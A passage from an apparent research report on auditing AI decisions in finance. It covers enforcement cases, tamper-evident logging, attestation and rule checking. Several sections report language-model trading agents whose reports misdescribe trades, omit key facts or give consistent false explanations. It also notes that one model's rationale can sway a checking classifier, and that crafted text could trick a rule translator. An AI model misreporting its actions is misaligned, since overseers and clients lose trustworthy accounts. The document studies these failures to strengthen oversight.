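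Han's claim about capability also rests on little evidence. The larger Llama model was less consistent than the smaller one in chains of more than ten agents, so only Claude Sonnet 5 supports the claim, and one model isn't enough to establish a trend. Han tested Claude in three arrangements with three runs per case, but ran the Llama models five times. Using fewer runs tends to raise the consistency score slightly. A system that chose between two verdicts by tossing a coin would average 75% over three runs and 69% over five. Claude's lead was probably too large for this difference to explain.

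Neither experiment isolates the effect of model size. On this evidence, a bank has more reason to ask who controls the serving software and the old versions than to choose a model by its size.

### Dependence on two underwriting systems

If many lenders rely on the same outside system, one update could prevent all of them from reproducing old decisions. Han measured how concentrated this reliance is using American mortgage filings, which name the automated system that evaluated each application. The filings cover 24.4 million applications to 4,487 institutions in the six largest reporting states from 2019 to 2023. Two systems, owned by the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, handled 78% to 90% of the automated evaluations each year. More than a third of the lenders sent over 99% of their automated evaluations through a single provider.

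The filings show that lenders depend on the same systems, but not that any lender lost the ability to verify a decision. Han acknowledges that this dependence is only a precondition for simultaneous audit failures. The filings don't record when the systems changed version or whether anyone kept the old versions. If the owners can rerun an application on the version that evaluated it, concentration might make auditing easier, because an auditor would need to consult only two archives. The filings also concern established mortgage underwriting systems, so they provide little evidence about how many lenders share the same language model.

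### What a matching replay shows

If a replay gives the original result, the auditor knows that the stored model and inputs can produce the stored output. Replaying decisions can help the auditor catch a lender that typed in a refusal by hand. But the replay would also match if the lender had run the model last week and backdated the record.

Records can also match even when they are incomplete. Khatchadourian tested this with 48 short runs in which every repeat of a case matched perfectly. Deleting all the tool calls from the records left the agreement at 100%, because the deletion affected every record in the same way. Checking each record for the tools its case required caught only half of the altered records, because the other cases didn't require any tools. Comparing the records with a second log, made as each tool finished, caught all of them.

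A system can also give the same decision repeatedly and be wrong. Khatchadourian wrote 108 versions of bank requests, such as a referral offer that might have expired, and used explicit rules to determine whether a checking system should allow the action, block it or ask for more evidence. Two systems judged each request three times. Jev, a classifier, gave its most common verdict for each request 98.7% of the time, but only 54.5% of its answers matched the rules. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, a language model, was slightly less repeatable (93.1%), but 82.6% of its answers matched the rules, so a bank that chose the more repeatable system would have chosen the less accurate one. Some of Jev's errors were harmless, and it never allowed a forbidden action, but it allowed the action in 36 of its 108 answers to requests that lacked necessary evidence.

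A model can give the same false explanation every time. Phi-2 always wrote the same text for the same prompt, so an auditor who replayed its account of the $92,000 loan would have got the same wrong reasons. Replay helps to test an explanation only if the auditor changes something. Han did this on the preserved model for the applicant whose score was 0.5580. Han changed three of the stated reasons one at a time, and each change turned the denial into a referral, as the explanation implied. Han could not have run this test on the refreshed model, because it didn't deny the applicant.

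The same method can show whether an explanation influences another system. In one of Khatchadourian's tests, Jev judged requests to grant a referral after the offer had expired. It approved 18 of 20 when the agent's written rationale was included and 1 of 20 when Khatchadourian removed the rationale. An exact replay would not have exposed this difference. The requests came from a single task, and removing the rationale also shortened the input, so the result may not generalise, but a bank that has one model check another could run the same comparison on its own cases.

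## Enforcement cases where the running system was not the approved one

A firm's explanations and replay tests concern the system the firm believes it was running. Regulators have found firms in trading, credit and compliance whose live systems worked differently, and an accurate explanation of the intended system would not have revealed the difference. In each case below, at least one of the six conditions for reliance (identity, inputs, execution, completeness, authority and fitness) failed.

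These cases show what such failures can cost but not how often they happen, because regulators learn of only some failures and tend to pursue the large ones. In several cases, the firm settled without admitting anything. The systems were order routers, forecasting models, scoring software and deposit machines, not language models. But a firm that runs a language model can make the same mistakes, because it also has to update servers, protect settings and keep test code out of live systems.

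### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In July 2012, Knight updated SMARS to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors, due to start on 1 August. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how the update failed.

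Knight meant the new code to replace a function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. To switch on the new code, Knight reused the yes-or-no setting on each order that had once switched on Power Peg. Engineers copied the new code to a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, so nobody noticed.

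Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved this count to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which could now keep trading after a customer's order was complete.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

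Before the market opened at 9:30 that morning, Knight's software sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software enforced the limit and their monitoring screen did not display it. In one attempt to fix the problem, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg there too.

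Identity failed because the eighth server was not running the approved code. As a result, authority also failed, because the trades went far beyond what customers had ordered. An engineer's explanation of the new function that morning would have been correct for only seven of the eight servers.

Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate about the firm's trading controls five months earlier. He was supposed to certify that the controls complied with the SEC's market access rule, which requires brokers to limit the risks of sending orders to exchanges. Because of a drafting error that he did not notice, he certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates, and all believed that Knight complied. But the reviews behind these certificates had never covered the possibility that SMARS might malfunction, so the signatures gave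 little assurance that the controls were adequate. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million the previous October, when one trading desk kept using test data from a weekend test of the firm's disaster recovery systems to quote prices on Monday morning. Knight fixed the system involved but did not broadly review whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

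### Two Sigma's altered forecasts

Two Sigma is an American investment firm that trades on forecasts from computer models. American authorities allege that its employee Jian Wu secretly altered live models for nearly two years. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the firm approved and released models Wu had designed, and he then changed their parameters. He had also allegedly tested them on data that misrepresented how they would perform. If the allegations are true, the models failed on both identity and fitness.

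The SEC has brought a parallel civil case, summarised in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025). The agency alleges that Wu changed at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023, and that he presented their forecasts as unique when his changes made them effectively copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models.

A copied forecast can do harm even if it is accurate. Suppose a firm buys $1 million of a stock for each independent model that favours it. If a second model copies the first, the firm buys $2 million based on one forecast. The SEC alleges that Two Sigma traded in amounts, concentrations and frequencies it had not intended, which cost some clients at least $165 million. Two Sigma repaid them. Prosecutors say Wu's inflated pay for one year came to about $23 million.

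In their announcement, prosecutors do not say how Two Sigma discovered the changes, but they allege that Wu then changed the parameters again to conceal what he had done. An auditor who inspected the live models at that point could have found a third set of parameters that matched neither the approved models nor the ones that had made the trades.

Two Sigma fired Wu in 2024, and he was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges in September 2025. In a December 2023 court filing, he denied responsibility for the losses and blamed the firm's "abysmally weak controls", as ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) reports. He also said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval.

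Wu has an obvious interest in claiming this, but the SEC's case against Two Sigma partly supports him. According to ThinkAdvisor, staff had warned that many employees had unrestricted access to a database of model parameters, and the SEC said that the firm waited four years to act. Two Sigma settled these and other charges for $90 million in January 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments* (2025). If Wu is right about the common practice, many other models may have differed from their approved versions, perhaps without any intent to deceive.

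### Test code in Equifax's scoring server

Equifax, one of America's largest credit reporting agencies, collects records of people's debts and payments and sells reports and scores to lenders. On 17 March 2022, it changed the code on a live scoring server. According to *In the Matter of Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025), an order from America's Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the change introduced "test code", and some calculations began to use a fixed date instead of the current one.

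Suppose someone last missed a payment in January 2020. By March 2022, 26 months had passed, but if the software's date was fixed at January 2021, it would have calculated 12. A scoring formula such as FICO's would then have run correctly on a wrong number that made the missed payment look more recent than it was.

Equifax corrected the code on 8 April, after three weeks. Its own analysis found that more than 600,000 people had received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were too low by 25 points or more. The CFPB concluded that thousands may have been offered worse terms on credit. Equifax agreed to a $15 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The CFPB's *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025) shows that the penalty also covered many failures in the company's handling of credit report disputes, so the amount does not show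 what the coding error alone cost Equifax.

For a lender that bought one of these scores, inputs failed, and nothing in the lender's own system could have revealed it.

Equifax sent misleading letters to some consumers who disputed other errors in their credit reports. It handled about 765,000 disputes a month and automatically generated letters explaining the outcomes. It told some consumers both that it had verified the disputed information and that it had deleted it. It told about 50,000 people the wrong outcome of their bankruptcy cases, and about 250,000 people that an investigation was still under way when it had finished. Equifax built these letters from standard text, so a firm can send false explanations at scale without a language model.

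Equifax also had no complete record of past disputes, so its staff had to piece them together from several systems. The CFPB ordered it to make everything about a dispute available in a single record for three years.

### Earnest's decline reasons

In July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with Earnest Operations, an American student lender, over the company's use of AI to assess applicants (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The office's *In the matter of Earnest Operations LLC* sets out the allegations, which Earnest denies.

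Under Earnest's written policy, a model recommended whether to lend and at what rate, and a senior credit officer or committee had to approve any exception. Until 2018, however, underwriters could override the model on both points, and Earnest had no set way to record when or why they did. For example, an underwriter could offer a better rate to someone with a job at a top law firm. Some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes. Even a perfect explanation of the model would not have explained these decisions. Authority failed because underwriters made exceptions that the policy did not let them make alone, and completeness failed because the records left those exceptions out.

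The reasons Earnest gave to declined applicants were also unreliable. Employees who declined an application manually had to choose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Earnest's models used the rank of the applicant's school, the type of degree and the average loan default rate at that school, but various versions of the menu omitted some of these factors. If the real reason was missing, the employee chose another. An applicant whose score fell because of their school could therefore have received a letter that gave a different reason.

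Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons automatically. When that model sometimes failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the underwriting model had declined the application, without any insight into how the underwriting model reached its decision. The employee had only the file and the outcome to go on, much like a chatbot asked the next day to explain a refusal.

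The Attorney General also alleged a failure of fitness. Earnest had not tested its models for worse outcomes among particular groups, and its use of school default rates until September 2017 made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than white ones. The settlement requires Earnest to run such tests every year, document every decision that involves an algorithm, and keep the documents for four years. For each application, Earnest must store the inputs, the model's prediction, how it used the prediction, and the outcome. It must also keep an inventory of each model's parameters and the dates the model was in use. Together these are most of an execution record, but the data required for each application do not include the reasons sent to the applicant, so an auditor would also need the letters.

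### Commonwealth Bank's missing reports

In 2012, Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced machines that let people deposit up to A$20,000 in cash at a time without identifying themselves. The bank had to report cash transactions of A$10,000 or more to AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency. From November 2012 to September 2015, it failed to send 53,506 of these reports on time, according to Investor Daily's *CBA admits AML/CTF contraventions*.

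Fox Business' *Commonwealth Bank Blames Coding Error for Alleged Breaches of Money-Laundering Law* reports that the bank blamed a coding error that followed an unrelated software update in late 2012. The machines took the cash and credited the accounts but did not create the reports. The bank said the error became apparent in 2015. This was an unusually pure failure of completeness, because a compliance officer had no false report or bad explanation to examine.

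In *CBA response to amended AUSTRAC and shareholder class action* (2018), Commonwealth Bank of Australia also admitted that its transaction monitoring had not worked as intended on some accounts between October 2012 and October 2015. It admitted errors in 98 cases where it had to report suspicious activity, including 53 late reports. The bank accepted that it had not properly assessed the risks of the machines but disputed that this amounted to 14 separate breaches. The Federal Court of Australia (2018) later declared that it did.

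In June 2018 the bank agreed to pay A$700 million, which AUSTRAC said would be the largest civil penalty in Australian corporate history if the court approved it. The sum was nearly twice the A$375 million the bank had set aside (Commonwealth Bank of Australia, 2018). Because the penalty covered all the breaches together, nobody can say how much of it was due to the coding error.

### AI that firms only claimed to use

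In March 2024, the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over claims that they used AI in ways they had not. Clients who relied on those claims received advice that the advertised system did not produce.

Attestation could expose an adviser's false claim about using AI if the claim is specific. A client could ask for proof that a named model processed their data before a particular trade, and an adviser without that model could not provide it. An adviser that claims only to "use AI" could run any small model, obtain a valid attestation and ignore the output. The client would also need proof that the model's output determined the trade.

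### Whether logs or attestation would have helped

The table gives a judgement on the other five cases. It assumes that each firm had kept a detailed log, or had attested the software running on its live systems and compared it with the approved version.

| Case | Detailed log | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Little difference unless software acted on it | Could have prevented it |
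| Two Sigma | Could have exposed it sooner | Could have prevented it if it covered the parameters |
| Equifax | Could have exposed it sooner | Depends on whether Equifax had approved the test code |
| Earnest | Could have exposed it sooner | No difference |
| Commonwealth Bank | Could have exposed it sooner if compared with the deposits | Probably no difference |

Knight could have compared a fingerprint of each server's code with the approved one before the market opened. Seven would have matched, and Knight could have disconnected the eighth and repaired it. But someone who forgets a server during an update can also forget it during the check, so the software would have to block orders from any server without a valid attestation. The SEC pointed to a cheaper remedy, a written rule that a second person must check each update. More logging would have done little, because Knight had already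 ignored 97 emails. A program that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it could have stopped the router early, whatever code was running.

At Two Sigma, the attestation would have had to cover the parameters, because employees could change them in a database without touching the program. A log of every change would also have helped, provided the people who could edit the parameters could not edit the log. Neither measure would have exposed the misleading test data, because Two Sigma would have approved and fingerprinted a model whose quality it had misjudged. The firm could have compared the models' forecasts to detect the copying.

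In the Equifax case, attestation would have helped only if the approved version did not contain the test code. If someone had approved the faulty update, the running code would have matched the approved version. A log of the date used in each calculation would have been more useful, because a simple program could have compared that date with the actual one and found the error on the first day.

At Earnest, an attestation could have proved which score the model gave, but it would not have stopped an employee from picking the wrong reason from the menu. If a log had kept the score, its main drivers, the final decision and the stated reason together, a program could have listed every override and every letter that gave a reason unrelated to the score.

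Commonwealth Bank's machines were probably running the software the bank had installed, so an attestation would have been valid even while the reports went missing. A log of the reports would have contained only genuine entries, so the bank needed to compare it with a separate record of cash deposits, much as Khatchadourian found deleted tool calls by checking the agents' records against a second log. The comparison would have shown about 50 large deposits a day with no matching report.

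## Logs and rule checks built for financial AI

Commonwealth Bank could have found its missing reports by comparing two sets of records because it had kept both. A firm that lets a language model place orders has to decide in advance what to record, since nobody can later recover a prompt or price it did not keep. It then has to convince outsiders that it has not changed the record. It can also check each proposed order against its rules before sending it, so that it does not have to rely on the model's reasons.

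### The record of one order

Suppose an agent manages a client's £1 million portfolio, and the client's mandate limits any one stock to 10% of it. The agent buys 9,000 shares of an invented company at £10.00, which makes up 9% of the portfolio. The firm could store these fields:

| Field | Example | Condition served |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 48,213 | Completeness |
| Model, prompt and code versions | Model release of 4 June, prompt version 31 | Identity |
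| Settings | Temperature zero, three permitted tools | Identity |
| Market data | £10.00, stamped 10:01:52 by the exchange | Inputs |
| Tool responses | Portfolio worth £1,000,000, none of this stock held | Inputs |
| Full output | The model's text, including "buy 9,000" | Execution |
| Checks passed | Position limit, list of banned stocks | Authority |
| Approver | Name, and approval at 10:02:05 | Authority |
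| Order number and trades | Sent at 10:02:11, 9,000 bought at £10.00 | Authority, completeness |
| Validation report | Test results for this version on British shares | Fitness |

Each field is evidence for a condition, but some of that evidence is weak. *FIDES-Live* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by the company DGrid AI in which ten language models traded with pretend money through an outside service. The researchers stored the model name that the service returned with each answer, but they warn that this name does not prove which weights ran. They received several different names for the DeepSeek and Claude models they had requested.

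The firm should store the model's full output as well as the decision its software extracted. *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* at first limited replies to 500 tokens (word fragments). This cut off one model's answer, and the study's software read the result as a decision not to trade. A log that contained only "no trade" would have hidden the mistake.

The software should also write the record while the agent works, because an account written afterwards may be invented. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes Raven-Agent, which trades on prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts on future events. Raven-Agent stores the markets it scanned, the ones it filtered out, its probability estimates and its reasons, so an auditor can see the trades it considered and rejected. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in trading, recommends logging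 prompts, retrieved documents and tool calls, and separating the agent's research from the software that sends orders. The order software can then keep its own log, which the agent cannot edit.

### Making changes visible

A log is tamper-evident if an outsider can detect later changes to it. The simplest method is a hash chain, in which the software computes each record's hash from the record's contents and the previous record's hash. Suppose the manager really approved the order at 10:04:30, after it had gone out, and an employee later changed the time to the 10:02:05 shown above. That one field changes every hash from that record onwards. (The hashes below are invented and shortened from 64 characters.)

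| Record | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 48,212 | 51d0 | 51d0 |
| 48,213 | 7c1e | b204 |
| 48,214 | e93a | 06f7 |
| 48,215 | 4b88 | d15c |

If the employee changes only the approval time, the stored hash 7c1e no longer matches the record. But the employee can recalculate all the later hashes, which takes minutes at most for a million records. As with a single hash, the firm therefore has to deposit the latest hash with an outsider, in this case at regular intervals.

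A hash chain is inconvenient for checking a single record. To connect that record to the latest hash, an auditor needs at least one 32-byte hash for every later record, or about 32 megabytes if a million follow. A Merkle tree makes this proof much shorter. The software hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains, called the root.

With four records, A, B, C and D, the software combines the hashes of A and B into one hash and those of C and D into another. It then combines these two into the root. To prove that C is in the log, the firm supplies C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor hashes C, combines that hash with the hash of D, combines the result with the hash for A and B, and compares the final hash with the published root. If anyone has altered C, the two will differ.

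This is an inclusion proof, and it needs one 32-byte hash for each level of the tree. A tree of 1,048,576 (2^20) records has 20 levels, so the proof takes 20 × 32 = 640 bytes. Doubling the number of records adds only 32 bytes.

The firm can also send the root to an outside time-stamping service, which signs it together with the current time. The signature shows that every record in the tree existed by then, so the firm can't write a record next month and backdate it. Replay tests alone could miss a backdated record. But if the firm stamps the root once a day at 18:00, the employee has almost eight hours to change the approval time without leaving a trace.

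If the firm publishes the root to only one outsider, it could still keep two versions of its log and show each to a different person. It should therefore give the same root to several parties, such as the client, the auditor and the supervisor. Each time it publishes a new root, it should also provide a similarly short proof that the new tree contains all the old records unchanged.

Many logs that use hashes lack this outside check. Tian and colleagues stored hashes for 7,299 trading rounds and 14,834 model calls, and every file matched its hash. They acknowledge that the matches show only that the files agree with their own index, not that an outside party has notarized them.

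### False inputs and missing runs

A tamper-evident log can contain a false input even when every hash is correct. If the agent's data feed showed £10.00 when the shares cost £12.50, the position check would pass at 9%, although 9,000 shares would cost £112,500, or 11.25% of the portfolio. The exchange's record of the trade would show the true price. But if the false input were the client's income or risk tolerance, the firm might hold the only record of it, and an auditor would have to ask the client.

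An unlogged run leaves no hash. The first remedy is to number each run before it starts. If the software assigns number 48,214 and then calls the model, deleting the record leaves a gap between 48,213 and 48,215. This works only if the agent cannot run without a number, so the firm should route every request through one gateway that holds the passwords for the model and the exchange.

An employee who controls the gateway can still bypass it, so the firm, or preferably an auditor, should compare the log with records that someone else keeps.

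| Compare the log with | What this can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange's trades | Orders with no record | Runs that led to no order |
| The loan system's applications and letters | Decisions with no record | Repeated runs on one application |
| The model provider's bill | Hidden repeat runs | Runs on another account or on the firm's own computers |

The lender that ran its model five times and logged only the refusal would pass the first two comparisons, but the provider's bill would show five calls and the log only one.

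The counts in such comparisons rarely match exactly. Tian and colleagues found 14,833 calls in their cryptocurrency database, 235 more than the decisions and reports in completed rounds account for. They attribute the difference to other attempts and recovery records. A further 840 files about individual attempts were unavailable, although the records of the completed rounds survived. The reported success rates exclude attempts that never produced a round, so they don't show how often the agents finished what they started.

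### Agents' reports compared with their accounts

A firm with good records can test what its agents report. In *AStockArena*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models simulated accounts of 1 million yuan each to trade ten stocks on Shanghai's STAR Market. The models made three decisions a day for 82 trading days and filed a report with each decision. The researchers compared the report, the order request, the simulator's response and the change in the account. Two of them with finance backgrounds also checked the models' stated reasons against the news and company announcements available at the time.

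The researchers examined 1,070 decision points with trades and found at least one gap at 73% of them. At 67% of the decision points, the report misused a source or left out an important fact. The standard was strict enough that a report could fail for justifying a purchase by revenue growth while ignoring heavy losses in the same document, even if everything it stated was true. The 67% also includes cases the researchers could not verify, but these account for only about 3 percentage points.

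Comparing reports with the account requires less judgement and found fewer problems. Qwen3 235B filed a valid report every time it traded but misdescribed the trade at 25% of those points, while DeepSeek V3.1 had no such errors. Profits did not reliably indicate either kind of problem. Claude Opus 4.5 earned the highest return, 10.84%, but had a gap at 68% of its trading points.

Liu and colleagues then recalculated the accounts without the trades that had evidence gaps, and the average return rose by 8.86 percentage points. This is weak evidence that well-supported trades earn more, because the filter affected about two-thirds of the trading points and so made the portfolios very different from the originals. The test also covered only four months and ten stocks.

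In Tian and colleagues' test, software did all the checking. After each round of cryptocurrency trading, the models had to report their cash, total value, holdings and number of completed orders in a fixed format. About 91% of the reports matched the account. The DeepSeek V3.2 service made valid decisions 98.7% of the time but filed accurate reports only 14.3% of the time. Of the 668 failed reports from all ten models, 397 were unreadable, cut off or empty, which a firm would notice immediately. The other 271 were readable. In one of them, the text correctly stated that no orders had gone through, but the field for completed orders contained a 2. The software did not check the text, so a report with a correct field and false text would have passed.

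The models could also commit to staying within limits, such as a minimum share of cash. They kept 97.6% of these commitments when they proposed no orders but only 62.6% when they did. Most of the broken commitments followed orders that the platform's risk check had blocked, which left the portfolio different from what those orders would have produced. Excluding the blocked proposals, the models kept 139 of 150 commitments, or 93%. An auditor would need a log that includes blocked orders to identify this cause.

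### Explanations that cite the log

Xia and colleagues recommend that trading systems keep unalterable logs linking each action to its inputs, evidence and model version, and that firms check what their agents cite, but they did not test the idea. With such a log, a firm could require every explanation to cite the order number and the hash of the market data behind the order, so that an auditor can look up both. If the agent writes that it bought because the price had fallen 4%, and the cited data show a fall of 1%, the explanation is false. Even if the data show a 4% fall, the agent may have bought for another reason, so the auditor still has to rerun the decision with a different price.

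Whether an explanation passes an audit can depend on which record the auditor checks it against. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) distinguishes explanations that match a structured report about a run from those that match the run's original log. If the report leaves out a failed tool call, an explanation that also omits it will match the report but not the log. In that study, only human reviewers could check explanations against the log. Similarly, for *AlphaQuanter* (2025), a stock-trading agent, three raters with doctorates judged whether the agent's stated information needs matched the tools it called. They reviewed 50 sampled inputs, but a firm making thousands of trades a day couldn't review every trade this way.

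In *Auditable by Construction*, Lunyakin (2026) built a search system for questions about company reports that links each piece of evidence to a page, a filing and a company. A small language model then answered 145 questions from FinanceBench, a public test, and cited its evidence. Its citations had an F1 score of 0.515 with this system and 0.463 with BM25, a standard keyword search. F1 combines the share of cited sources that are right with the share of right sources that are cited, and a perfect score is 1. About 17% of the evidence that BM25 retrieved concerned the wrong company, compared with none for Lunyakin's system, which excludes evidence about other companies.

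The answers did not improve with the citations, as the automatic scorer marked 11.0% correct with the new system and 11.7% with BM25. The scorer was strict, so the true shares are probably higher. Even so, an auditor could still have traced the evidence behind many wrong answers. The search was easier than in practice because it covered only 189 pieces of evidence instead of full filings.

*Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a common format for AI agents' claims, so that any auditor can check them, whichever company built the agent. Each claim belongs to one of four types. A measurement points to a stored record, a citation points to a document, an inference names its premises and rule, and an analogy names a similar case. Software checks the claim and marks it verified, rejected or unverifiable. In the paper's example, an insurance agent quotes an applicant a price because the applicant's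 debts are below 40% of income, the credit score is at least 700, and there have been no insurance claims in three years. The software looks up the three facts, applies the pricing rule again, and confirms that the policy document contains the rule.

The check on the inference shows that the price follows from the premises and the rule, but not that the agent used them to choose it. A language model could choose the price on other grounds and then cite a rule that gives the same result, and the software would mark the claim verified. The insurer can avoid this by letting the rule set the price and using the language model only to collect the facts. The software also marks an analogy without a similarity score as verified if it can calculate any similarity at all. Kadaboina acknowledges that the format does not stop someone from fabricating a source at a web address they control.

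Kadaboina used a program to check the procedure in 38,563 possible states and found no violation of its rules, one of which is that nobody sees a claim without a recorded verification. The software also passed 84 tests. These results concern the record-keeping procedure, and the insurance example used mock data. The only pilot tested an alternative, in which several language models reviewed computer programs and voted. They caught 98% of the faulty programs but flagged 27% to 51% of the supposedly correct ones, depending on which models voted. Some of these flagged programs had defects, so the true false-alarm rate was lower.

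| Proposal | Built and tested | Only designed |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable evidence (Lunyakin) | Search and citations on 145 questions | Labels that separate causes from coincidences, review by experts |
| Checkable claims (Kadaboina) | Procedure, software and a mock insurance case | Use by a regulated firm |

### Checking the order itself

A firm can check an order without relying on anything the agent writes about it. The software in *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions* checks the proposed order against the client's cash and holdings, the broker's fees and a list of rules. It rejects an order that spends more cash than the client has, buys a stock outside the permitted list, or puts too much money into one stock or theme. It also rejects wasteful orders, such as a $900 purchase split into two orders of $450. The broker in the test charges $2.50 for each $1,000 or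 part of it, so the split raises the total fee from $2.50 to $5.00.

The researchers gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 24 difficult scenarios, with three runs of each under three kinds of instructions. These shares of the runs broke no rule:

| Instructions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 60% | 53% |
| Rules added in words | 58% | 57% |
| Fee arithmetic already done | 100% | 99% |

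With the basic prompt, GPT-5.5 failed because it split orders wastefully or made them too small, while Opus usually failed because it gave no amounts. The researchers chose sums close to where the fee changes, so these rates do not show how often the models give invalid advice in ordinary use. The difference between the rows is more informative, because telling the models the rules barely helped, while doing the arithmetic for them removed almost every error. A firm should therefore calculate fees and limits in ordinary software and let the language model choose among the permitted orders.

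Tian and colleagues ran a similar check during live paper trading. Each portfolio had to keep at least 20% in cash and no more than 30% in any one cryptocurrency. The check blocked 87 of 219 valid proposals that contained orders, or 40%. Portfolios also failed the check in 760 rounds in which the agent had validly chosen not to trade, nearly always because existing holdings had moved past a limit. A firm that checks only new orders would miss those breaches.

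Such a check serves authority, but only if the software can stop the order, which Knight Capital's $2 million account limit could not do.

### Translating a rule into logic

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a stricter check based on Lean 4, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel verifies every proof. A compliance officer writes a rule in English, and Aristotle, an AI system made by Harmonic, translates it into Lean. When a trading agent proposes an order, other software intercepts it and turns "this order obeys the rules" into a statement to prove. The software blocks the order unless the kernel accepts the proof.

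The proof guarantees that the order satisfies the rule as written in Lean. It can't guarantee that the Lean version means what the officer meant. One of Rashie's examples is "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital". Suppose the firm starts the day with $10 million and the agent proposes three purchases of $900,000. At least three translations are reasonable:

| Translation | First order | Second order | Third order |
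|---|---|---|---|
| Each order is at most 10% of the opening capital | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Each order is at most 10% of the capital still left | Allow | Allow | Block |
| The day's orders total at most 10% of the opening capital | Allow | Block | Block |

The kernel could correctly verify the result in every row. If the officer meant the third rule but Aristotle wrote the first, the firm would have valid proofs for $1.8 million of forbidden purchases. Contradictory rules are worse, because if a firm enters two of them as axioms (statements that Lean assumes to be true), Lean can prove anything, including that a banned trade is allowed.

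Rashie accepts that translation is the system's main weakness. An attacker might word a text so that Aristotle mistranslates a banned action as a permitted one. Rashie suggests a fixed table that links each financial term to one symbol, and a trial period in which compliance staff compare the system's verdicts with their own. The trial should include cases near the limits, because all three translations above give the same result for a single order of $500,000.

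Rashie provides code and a demonstration with the proposal but reports no experiment on real or simulated trades. The claimed speed of 5 microseconds per check comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, a language for controlling access to computer systems, and trading rules may take longer to check. Rashie also claims, without support, that the finished system would make a firm "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations". The kernel relies on other software for the capital figure, so a false figure can produce a valid proof for a forbidden trade.

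Rashie would also use a language model to turn a failed proof into the reason sent to a declined customer. The model would at least start from the rule that blocked the application. But it could still misstate that rule, as models misstated the SHAP values they received, so the lender would have to check these explanations too.

### Cost, privacy and retention

Such detailed logs are cheap to store. In Tian and colleagues' cryptocurrency test, the average model call used about 14,300 word fragments, counting both prompt and answer. At roughly four characters each, a million calls take up about 57 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Hashing delays an order far less than the language model does, and firms can add the time stamp after the trade.

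Staff cost more, because someone has to investigate each mismatch between the log and the exchange's records. Liu and colleagues needed two reviewers to go through 1,384 trades. A firm with little money should start by logging what nobody else keeps, such as prompts, tool responses and blocked orders, because the exchange already has a record of the trades.

The privacy objection is more serious, because a full record contains a client's holdings or an applicant's debts. The published root reveals none of this. An inclusion proof gives the auditor one record and 20 hashes of other data, and those hashes reveal nothing if each record includes a secret random number. The firm can also hash each field separately, so an auditor can check who approved an order and when without seeing the client's name.

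Privacy rules may require a firm to delete personal data it no longer needs, while other laws set minimum periods for keeping records. A firm can delete records from a log designed to reveal changes if it stores them separately and keeps only their hashes in the tree. When it deletes a record and its random number, the hash stays and the proofs for all other records still work. The firm should log each deletion, with the reason and the person who approved it, so that an employee cannot use privacy as a pretext for destroying evidence. Once the record is gone, nobody can check the decision it documented. A lender that deletes a declined applicant's file after one year can't answer a complaint the following year, even if every remaining hash is correct.

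## Hardware attestation and tests of hosted models

A tamper-evident log can still contain the wrong model name, because the firm or its provider enters it. To show which model ran, the firm needs evidence that neither its own staff nor its provider could have made up. A processor with a built-in signing key can supply some of this evidence. A bank that uses a hosted model running without such hardware has to test the model's outputs instead.

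### The roles in remote attestation

Remote attestation lets one party check what software a distant computer has loaded. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, describe an architecture for it called RATS, which they wrote for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a body that develops internet standards. Suppose a lender sends its loan applications to an outside scoring company, which runs its model on a rented server. The RATS roles would then look like this:

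| Role | In this example |
|---|---|
| Attester | The server that computes the score |
| Endorser | The chip maker, which vouches for the processor's signing key |
| Reference value provider | The program's developer, who publishes the hash of the approved version |
| Verifier | An independent service that checks the server's evidence |
| Relying party | The lender, which decides whether to use the score |

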